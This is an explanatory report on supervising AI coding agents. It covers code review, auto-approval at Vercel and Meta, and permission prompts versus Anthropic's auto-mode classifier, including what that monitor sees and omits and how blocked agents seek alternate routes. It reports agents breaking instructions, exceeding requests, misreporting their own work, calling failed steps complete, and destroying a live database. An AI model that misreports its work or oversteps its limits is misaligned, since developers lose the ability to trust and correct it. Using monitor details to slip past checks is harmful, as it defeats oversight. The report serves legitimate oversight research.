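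By Tessl's account, Lopopolo's team stopped reading the code and came to trust its quality "by necessity", when a third engineer joined and the team could no longer keep up with the reviews. The team hadn't shown that reading the code was useless. Engineers then spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they gave that job to agents too. Lopopolo doesn't know how well the design of such a codebase will hold up over years.

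In July 2025, Dex Horthy's company HumanLayer tried letting agents write code without anyone reading it, and later gave this up. By Osmani's account, nobody read the code for about four months. *Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026) describes the problem this causes. When a fault appears that agents can't fix, users have to wait while an engineer investigates code that people stopped reading months earlier. Horthy blames the way AI companies train coding models, which rewards passing tests but doesn't penalise code that will be hard to change later.

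Horthy admits that existing benchmarks can't prove this. HumanLayer's attempt also began before the models of November 2025, which many developers found much more reliable. But StrongDM's AI team started in the same month as HumanLayer, with the same generation of models, and still defends the approach. The difference may come from StrongDM's scenarios or from the software each team was building.

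Letting agents run also raises the question of who is responsible for the result. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules overturn the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulators aren't prepared for this. navan.dev replies that people are still responsible for what ships, but now through the pipeline they design. That establishes who is to blame after a failure, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to stop the bad change beforehand.

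### Leaving only some changes unread

Few companies have stopped reading code altogether. At the software company PostHog, agents write about 70% of pull requests and people skim at least 80% of those, according to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, so at most about 14% of all its pull requests are written by agents and not skimmed. Osmani would leave the code for a task unread only if a machine can check the result easily, often and in a way that is hard to fake, such as in a nightly job that fixes a single kind of style error.

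Vercel uses an AI classifier to decide which changes a person must review. It reads each change's title, description and diff, and has to quote lines from the diff before it rates the risk. Changes to payments, security or stored data should be rated high-risk and go to a person, while an agent approves low-risk ones. The classifier rates 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the rest can merge without human review unless another rule stops them. It rates a change as low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. The shop's edit to `month_end` doesn't mention payments, so it might well merge without human review.

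Engineers at Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. Those 513 are 43% of the total, the same share that Vercel gives for voluntary reviews, so authors may have asked for review of the changes they were less sure about. Even if review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The result suggests that skipping review of low-risk changes rarely lets through serious, visible faults. But it can't rule out a small benefit from review, and a revert count misses faults that nobody has noticed.

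The one rollback linked to an incident during Vercel's experiment came from a change that the classifier had rated high-risk and a person had reviewed and approved. Vercel's supporters can fairly call this a failure of human review, though a single case doesn't show how many other bad changes reviewers stopped.

Meta has done this on a much larger scale. Its system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. A risk model first excludes the riskier ones, with stricter limits for sources that haven't earned an exemption. An automated reviewer must then place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. The change then goes through automatic tests and other checks. Adams and colleagues report that engineers revert these changes a third as often as others, and that they cause production incidents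 a fiftieth as often.

Much of that gap probably comes from choosing safe changes in the first place. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would be more than 13 times as likely as an unflagged one to cause an incident, before anyone had reviewed either. To measure what human review adds, Meta or Vercel would have to send a random half of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to a person.

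## The case for reading the code before it ships

Vercel and Meta let low-risk changes merge without anyone reading them, but many engineers think a person should understand every change. In a blog post, the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) suggested that teams might require at least one member to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. Teams could still use auto-approve and let agents run unattended for long periods, because someone would read the code after the agent had stopped.

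Supporters argue that a team can't safely change code it doesn't understand, that mistakes are easier to fix early, and that somebody has to answer for what ships. These arguments are independent, and they don't all require the same kind of reading.

### Understanding the program

The argument from understanding is much older than coding agents. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up as they work, and that the program text is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of something can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

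A programmer who has the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the real world, why it is written that way, and how to change the program to meet a new demand. In the shop's case, she would know that `month_end` determines when customers pay, and that the sales report therefore needs a separate fix.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. One group had built it, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of their main proposals made no use of features described at length in the documentation, and would have added patches that ruined the design. The first group spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives.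 Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

Naur said a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and giving useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He based this on two cases he knew first-hand or from people involved, and limited his conclusion to "certain kinds of large programs".

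When an agent writes the code, the theory of the program may never have existed. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) points out that Naur described people who understood a program and then left, but a team that hands the thinking to AI can ship changes that nobody has ever understood.

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls a team's loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt". Her main example is a student team that was building a product quickly and found, by week eight, that simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports a similar example from Storey, in which someone generated code with AI and then couldn't change it because every attempt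 broke something else.

A single student team is weak evidence, especially without a comparison team that wrote its own code. Storey accepts that developers have always worked with gaps in their understanding, but says AI makes the gaps grow faster and makes them harder to notice.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and found many accounts of people losing their understanding of code that worked and passed its tests, and noticing only when they had to change or explain something. But the search terms included "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so the review mostly found people who were already worried, and it doesn't estimate how common the problem is. It also describes firmer evidence from a controlled study by Alakmeh and colleagues. People guided through a task by AI could complete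 it but were significantly worse at explaining their work and applying what they had learned to other situations.

### Whether reading is enough

Naur's essay supports the claim that engineers need to understand the code, but not that they can do so by reading it. He thought program text and documentation could never pass on the theory by themselves. New programmers had to work closely with people who already had it, much as a music student plays under a teacher's guidance. An engineer who reads an agent's diff has no such colleague to ask. The agent may have reasoned about the design, but Osmani notes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that teams rarely keep that reasoning with the code.

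Reading worked very well for Naur's first group, though, because they already understood the compiler. An engineer who knows the shop's software may see the edit to `month_end` and think of subscriptions, while a newcomer who reads the line just as carefully may see only a date correction. Reading may therefore be better for keeping an existing understanding up to date than for creating one. If so, a team that stops reading could do well from memory until agents have replaced most of the code its members knew.

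Some practitioners directly check whether developers understand the code. Tavantzis and colleagues describe an agent setup that quizzes developers about generated code and blocks the commit until they can explain it. This requires more of an engineer than scrolling through a diff, and comes closer to what Naur meant by having a theory of the program.

Naur recommended throwing away the text of a dead program and letting a new team solve the problem afresh. Agents make rewriting much easier, and Storey suggests having one reimplement a feature with different tests or a new design to help a team rebuild its understanding. But Naur expected the benefit to come from people solving the problem. If an agent does the rewrite alone, the team may end up with a second program it doesn't understand.

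The team may also need less understanding because the agent can supply it. An agent can answer questions about code and propose changes that fit it, which is part of what Ryle's definition requires. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from documentation alone, but he was writing about human programmers in 1985. If today's agents can work out a design from the code each time they need it, his argument is much weaker. Engineers can find out by checking whether software that agents maintain becomes harder to change.

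### Catching mistakes early

*The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), by a developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts agents' mistakes by how far their effects spread. Its examples come from several months of using Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, mostly to change existing software.

| What the mistake affects | Example | When people find it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own progress | The agent misdiagnosed a failed build and changed the wrong settings. | Usually before committing the code |
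| The team's current round of work | A build ran out of memory, and the agent raised the limit without asking why it used so much. | Later in the same round, often by a colleague |
| How easily the team can change the code later | The agent rebuilt a component that already existed elsewhere. | Perhaps weeks or months later |

The developer worries most about the last kind, where more than 20 years of programming experience helped most. Suppose an agent at the shop writes a new date function for a refund report instead of reusing an existing one. Both functions give the right answer today. A year later, somebody corrects one but leaves the other unchanged because they don't know it exists.

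The article dates from March 2025, when agents were much weaker, and it covers one person's experience and gives no count of how often each mistake occurred. The developer couldn't imagine AI writing 90% of their code autonomously within a year, but thought it might assist with that much. Intercom now says agents drive over 93% of pull requests in its two main codebases. The distinction between autonomous work and assistance still matters at Google, where AI writes most of the production code but people are involved in most changes.

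Better agents probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a duplicated function can still take months to cause trouble, whoever writes it. That delay is a reason to review code before it ships, even if reviewers find fewer problems.

How early to check depends on the kind of mistake. The Thoughtworks developer found that agents often misunderstood incomplete requirements, and advises catching this at the beginning of the work. By the time an engineer reads the diff, the agent has already built the wrong thing, and a question about the plan would have taken less work. But neither the plan nor the running program is likely to reveal a duplicated function, so a person or a tool has to look at the code. The developer recommends software that detects duplication, but adds that it can't catch everything.

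Lopopolo's argument that "corrections are cheap" works well for code that nothing else uses yet. An agent can replace the shop's second date function in minutes on the day it appears. Once other features depend on that function, someone has to check which of them rely on its particular behaviour before the agent replaces it.

### Someone to answer for the change

Being responsible for a code change can mean being able to explain it or accepting the consequences if it fails. A person who approves a change without reading it can accept the consequences but can't explain the change, so supporters of reading code before it ships call that approval a formality.

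Several large open-source projects require contributors to be able to explain their changes. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* makes the person who submits a change responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code in it. Agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the work. Under the project's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, people who can't defend everything in a change shouldn't submit it. If they do, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer who pushed for written rules on AI didn't commit to enforcing them.

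LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read all AI-generated code and text before asking anyone else to. It also bans agents from acting in the project's online spaces without human approval, except for a bot that maintains certain build files. Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, requires two trusted developers to review each change, and the author can count as one. People who submit changes they don't understand risk losing that trusted status. Mozilla's *Firefox AI Coding Policy* expects contributors to be able to explain every change, so that reviewers are checking "the work of a human, not the output of a tool".

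These projects are fairly typical of those that have written rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 AI policies, 245 of them from GitHub's 2,000 most popular projects and the rest from other well-known projects and organisations. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Zig, a programming language, and yt-dlp, a video downloader, ban AI from every kind of contribution. About two-thirds of the policies require a high level of human involvement, and 43.4% make the contributor accountable, though at least one project tells contributors that they don't need to fully understand every line.

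Hora and colleagues also counted testing and similar work as high involvement, so some of the projects in the two-thirds figure may not require people to read the code. They found no policy in most of the 2,000 popular projects.

These rules exist largely to protect reviewers' time. LLVM said when it announced its policy that it had received more AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025. Byers (2025) reported in *AI coding policy* that Chromium reviewers were starting to struggle with more changes and, in some cases, worse ones. An open-source project can't assume that a stranger will be around to repair a bad change, so it asks for the work up front. A company that employs the author has less need for such a rule.

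Companies differ widely in how much review they require. GitLab's *Operating Principles* for one of its codebases call for two reviewers on every change, except in the most urgent situations. At the messaging company Customer.io, AI approves over 60% of pull requests, according to *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. Vercel says it stayed compliant with SOC 2, a security auditing standard, while letting low-risk changes skip human review.

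According to a Financial Times report relayed in *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), Amazon adopted a stricter rule in March 2026 that would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives companies a reason to prevent software defects but leaves them to decide how, including whether anyone reads the code. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defects, even if nobody proves they were careless. They are liable whether or not a person approved the change. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The harm it covers includes injury, property damage and the loss of personal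 data files, so a subscriber couldn't use it to claim for a late charge.

Osmani takes a middle position. He holds that whoever merges a change owns it, because a team can't call a model at 3 a.m. to answer for a failure. But he also says the idea that a person reads every line "is over", and he would match the amount of review to the harm a mistake could do. A settings change might need an automatic check and a glance, while a change to payments would need tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who owns that system. For most changes, whoever merges would answer for the choice of checks, much as a manager answers for other people's work. That responsibility doesn't ensure that anyone could explain the edit to `month_end`.

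### Compilers and libraries

Supporters of intervention reply that engineers have always relied on code they didn't read. Hardly anyone inspects the machine instructions a compiler produces, or reads all the libraries (packages of ready-made code) their software uses.

The comparison with compilers has a serious weakness, because a request to an agent leaves far more open than source code does. A programming language has rules that fix what a valid program means, and the compiler has to preserve that meaning. Engineers can therefore decide what the software does by writing the source code, without reading the compiler's output. The shop's agent could include the missing orders by changing `month_end` or by changing only the report. Both repairs satisfy the request, but changing `month_end` also moves the subscription charges. Storey notes that AI accepts vague requests, fills the gaps and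 produces plausible results that may miss the intent.

An agent may write different code each time, and often there is no standard for judging that code until someone decides what the request should have meant. Compilers also vary, but the language's rules provide a standard, so two compilers can turn the same program into different instructions and both be right.

Engineers also keep their source code after compiling it, so they can always produce the machine instructions again. With an agent, they usually keep the generated code, and the request ends up in a log. The next change starts from the generated code, so engineers have to read it, just as they would have to read a compiler's output if they kept only that and threw away the source.

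An agent's job is more like a compiler's when it has a detailed specification or when the existing software already defines the right answer. For example, an agent may be asked to make a function faster without changing its results. For tasks like this, a machine can compare the old and new versions over many inputs, which weakens the case for reading every line.

Libraries are a closer comparison, because they too can have vague descriptions and unexpected behaviour. But a popular library has many users who report faults, and usually maintainers who know how it works. Compilers have the same advantage. LLVM's contributors must read AI-generated code before it goes into tools whose code other engineers trust without reading. By contrast, code that an agent wrote for the shop this afternoon may not have been read by anyone.

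### Tests and partial reviews

Tests can preserve some of a team's understanding. If someone at the shop had written a test checking that March's subscription charge falls on 31 March, the agent's edit would have failed it, even if nobody remembered the connection. Storey recommends tests that record what the software is for, so that a failure shows when the software has drifted from that purpose.

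But such a test records the date and may not record the reason for it, and the agent may treat the test as outdated. Osmani warns that agents sometimes change how software behaves and then rewrite a test to match, and he advises people to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code. An engineer who follows this advice could leave much of the code unread if the tests already cover what matters, but the shop's tests didn't.

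Supporters of intervention also point out that human review was never thorough. In *Review is the bottleneck now*, North (2026) describes the old routine, in which a colleague "glances at your diff, nods, and you merge". If that was all review involved, teams may not lose much by dropping it.

In that routine, however, a person had written the code and usually understood it, so someone could still explain the change even if the reviewer was careless. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the only person who ever looks at it. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code" while reviewing an agent's pull request. The weakness of old reviews is therefore a good reason not to require a second reader for code a person wrote, but a poor reason to ship an agent's code that nobody has read.

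Requiring even one person to read each change limits how much a team can produce. Tavantzis and colleagues quote a practitioner whose rule is never to generate more than they can review in a sitting. An engineer who follows this rule can run several agents at once but has to stop them when unread changes start to pile up.

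## Whether people catch dangerous actions by approving each one

By the time an engineer reads the diff, an agent's command to wipe a database has already run. A permission prompt lets them stop the command first, but only if they notice the danger, and most people didn't in a trial that Anthropic published in August 2026.

### Prompts and allow-rules

People who use Claude Code in manual mode can get fewer approval prompts by choosing "don't ask again" or by writing allow-rules, which approve a kind of action in advance. A narrow rule might let the agent run the project's tests, while a broad one might allow every command that starts with `python`. The broad rule is close to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

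Broad rules are common. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules like the Python one. The last two figures appear to be shares of all users, not just of those who wrote a rule. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

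Many people who nominally approve each action therefore no longer see prompts for the most powerful ones. If the shop's engineer had allowed all Python commands, and the agent had rebuilt the stored reports with a Python script, no prompt would have appeared.

### What auto mode checks

Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules, so the commands they covered go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the action before deciding. In Anthropic's tests in March, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second cut that to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

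The classifier receives the person's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action, or the results of tool calls, which might contain hostile instructions from a web page. Leaving these out also hides useful information. If the shop's agent reads an existing script and then runs it, the classifier receives the command but not the script's contents.

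Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions the classifier blocks by default, including running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data outside, changing production systems, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. The classifier should also block actions the person has ruled out in conversation, for example by saying "don't push". But it rereads the conversation each time to find these limits, so a limit can be lost when the harness summarises a long session, while a deny-rule in the settings stays in place.

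When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the person to approve the action, and auto mode resumes once they do. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, so the classifier can block 19 actions in a session without triggering a request for approval, though Claude Code normally shows a notice of each block. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, which removes some of the occasions when an engineer who supervises by intervention would have stepped in.

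Anthropic described auto mode on 25 March 2026 and first offered it as a preview to customers on the Team plan (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. An update later made it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan; timwei (2026), in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, dates this update to 25 September. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also be the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another mode could keep it, and companies can turn auto mode off.

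### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

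The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
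| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than a person alone.

People also rarely caught the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They caught 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, or six of 116. If the two checks had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some of these commands probably looked harmless, so both checks missed them.

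The 89% is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless commands auto mode also blocked, since a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't give that number for the trial. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March, measured on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, makes it unlikely that auto mode was blocking indiscriminately. But in the same tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

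Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to ship more pull requests, so it had an interest in the result. It doesn't list the dangerous commands in its article or say who chose them. That matters because a classifier with a long list of forbidden actions should do well on commands that resemble the list.

### Why the testers missed so much

Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many prompts. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may be due to differences in which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

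Fatigue within the session explains little of the gap with auto mode. Testers early in a session already missed five out of six dangerous commands. If every tester had done as well as this early group, they would have caught about 180 commands instead of 143.

The testers may not have cared much about the damage a command could do, since nothing in the test environment belonged to them. Those who wanted to finish the job had little reason to refuse a command. An engineer whose own database is at risk would probably check more carefully, though she may also have approved thousands of harmless prompts by then and be paying less attention.

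Approval prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had auto-approved the action. In 31, the prompt gave too little information because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains. Unclear prompts can't fully explain the trial's results, since its commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous, but they would make real prompts harder to judge than those in the trial.

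The closest independent comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, who didn't work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's trial.

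Yan's participants also had nothing at stake, so low stakes alone can't explain Anthropic's 13.6%. But their prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused, which gave people a reason to keep reading. Refusals also varied widely by type of action. 79% of participants blocked a public post about the user's travels, but only 12% blocked an unrequested call to the airport. Some may not have minded the call, even though Yan counted it as overreach.

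Another of Yan's groups is relevant to the suggestion that agents should ask for approval less often. A model approved eight of the harmless actions and sent the other ten actions, including all seven that overreached, to the 44 people in this group. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight seconds in the first group, but blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions. Fewer and better-chosen prompts didn't make people any better at refusing. But the day was too short for much fatigue to build up, so the result is weak evidence of how an engineer would handle a hundredth prompt.

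### Careful approvers and careful readers

An average of 13.6% could mean that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that a few people catch nearly all of them and the rest catch none. Each tester saw only one such command, so the trial can't show which is true. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode was "arguably a regression". Such people can take some reassurance from the trial, since auto mode also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers caught, but the results don't show how they would compare with auto mode on less obvious dangers.

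Developers' own accounts suggest that careful approval is uncommon. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more casually.

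People may frequently approve actions without being content with them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that decisions depended on the risk, whether the action fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may just be tired. If a tool turned ten hurried approvals into an allow-rule, it would stop asking the person about those actions.

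None of this shows that people are bad at reading diffs, because Anthropic's testers judged single commands in the middle of a task, whereas a reviewer sees the finished change and chooses when to read it. Wu and colleagues found that reviewing code carefully and approving actions carefully are largely separate habits. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading code has its own failures, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found with 36 people who checked agents' work.

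### Why people reject more plans than commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more closely. They probably do, but a plan is also more likely to need changing than a command that lists some files. Claude Code users ask for changes to a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", so a rejection may only mean that the person wants to add a step. People who turn on plan mode also usually do so because they want to read the plan.

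Wu and colleagues provide some independent support for Anthropic's reading. The most common reason developers gave for interrupting an agent, selected by 65%, was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to step in more over whether the agent is doing what they want than over whether a command is safe, perhaps because they know what they want but would have to work out what the command does.

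The shop's engineer, for example, knows that the accountant corrects the stored reports by hand. If the agent's plan included rebuilding those reports to check its repair, she could object before anything ran, whereas the classifier would have no information about the corrections unless somebody mentioned them. But the plan might not include the rebuild, and one of the options for approving a plan also puts the session into auto mode. If she chose that option, she might not approve anything else before the diff.

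Some engineers approve actions themselves only for certain kinds of work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Kai, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who uses auto mode for all his coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he switches out of auto mode and checks each review before it goes out.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

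Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

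Unlike the trial, these sessions involved real projects, but the comparison has a different weakness because users chose their own mode, and auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so people in manual mode may have been working where an agent could do more damage. Some will also have had broad allow-rules, so the harmful command may never have triggered an approval prompt. The figures therefore describe manual mode as people actually use it, not what happens when somebody looks at every action.

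The percentages are also based only on flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common per session in auto mode, despite the lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions. The comparison is consistent with the trial, but would be weak evidence on its own.

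### When the request leaves the limits unstated

Outside researchers have tested the classifiers on harder cases than an obviously dangerous command. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks that make the user's aim clear but leave the limits on what the agent may do unclear. Some ask the agent to delete old files from several projects without saying whose files it may delete.

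In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on Claude Code and two rivals with similar checkers, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They then added the missing limits to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved in the original runs | Approved when rechecked with the limits stated |
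|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 8% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 20% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 20–26% |

Without the limits, none of the checkers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Claude Code's checker also blocked 37% of the permitted actions, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's tests on ordinary work. The checkers mostly lacked the information they needed, and more capable models didn't solve this. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

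These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's trial because the tasks are different. A classifier can recognise a command that would be dangerous in almost any project, but it can't enforce a limit the user hasn't stated. The user could enforce that limit in principle, though Yang and colleagues didn't test whether people would catch the same actions. Anthropic found a similar weakness in March. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

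Codex's checker rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. Another problem is that a low risk rating can outweigh poor authorisation. In one run with the limits stated, the checker approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it judged the effects to be small or reversible.

Cursor has a similar mode, also called Auto-review. Cursor says its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions get through. Outside firms have also deliberately attacked Claude Code's auto mode, and Anthropic has used some of their findings to strengthen it.

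Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the limits included, none of the agents attempted a forbidden action. But those limits came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. The shop's engineer would have to remember the accountant's corrections before the agent starts and tell it to leave the stored reports alone.

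## Whether anyone notices when an agent has gone wrong

Supervision by intervention works only if the engineer notices that something is wrong, and a silent failure gives her no reason to look.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* has the largest count of failures in real use. The researchers had an AI model search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and kept 16,118 of them. They sorted the failures into groups, and a failure can belong to more than one.

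| What the agent did | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.9% |

The researchers counted only failures that a developer complained about in the chat, so the table leaves out mistakes that developers missed or fixed by hand without comment. This also partly explains why, among failures whose outcome was clear from the log, the agent fixed 91% after an objection and only 3% unprompted. If an agent corrected itself before anyone objected, the failure wouldn't appear in the data.

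### Failures that show themselves

Failures are easiest to notice when the agent asks for something, hits an error or gets caught in a loop. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Malformed commands usually produce an error message at once, and agents fixed about a fifth of those with a visible outcome without being prompted.

Endless loops seem to be fairly rare in current agents. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine recent models 69 long software projects. Each project had 5 to 15 steps, and at every step the agent had to build on its own earlier code. All three researchers work at Klavis AI, which built the benchmark. Agents had two to four hours for each step, but only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. An agent stuck in an endless loop would have used all its time, so such loops can explain few of the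 failures.

In another common pattern, the agent admits that the work is incomplete. In 26% of failed steps, the agent named a failing check or a missing feature in its final report and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. An engineer who read the report would know to step in.

Some failures are obvious but come to light too late. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, destroyed it and told the developer. The title gives the agent's message, which is Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Backups recovered only part of the data.

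An agent that is heading in the wrong direction often gives no message saying so, but a person can see it happening. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* describes a case in which a Thoughtworks developer asked an agent to move a web application to new technology. The agent tried to convert the whole interface at once instead of converting one part first and checking that it worked with the server. Anyone watching the list of changed files could have seen this and stopped it.

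Wrong diagnoses made up 11.6% of the failures in the session logs. In one example, an agent blamed stale stored data for a build failure that a particular file had caused. Agents most often misdiagnosed problems because they acted before looking at enough of the project. An engineer who knows the software may recognise the mistake within a minute, but only if she is reading what the agent does.

An engineer can tell little about whether an agent succeeded from how long it took. Zeng and colleagues found that when the same model passed a step in some attempts and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long.

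### Work that looks finished

In 52% of the failed steps in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problem. These silent failures were twice as common as failures in which the agent mentioned a gap. Most of the remaining failed steps ended without a final report.

The table compares how often all steps failed with how often they failed after the agent had reported success without naming a gap.

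| Model | All steps | Steps reported complete with no gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
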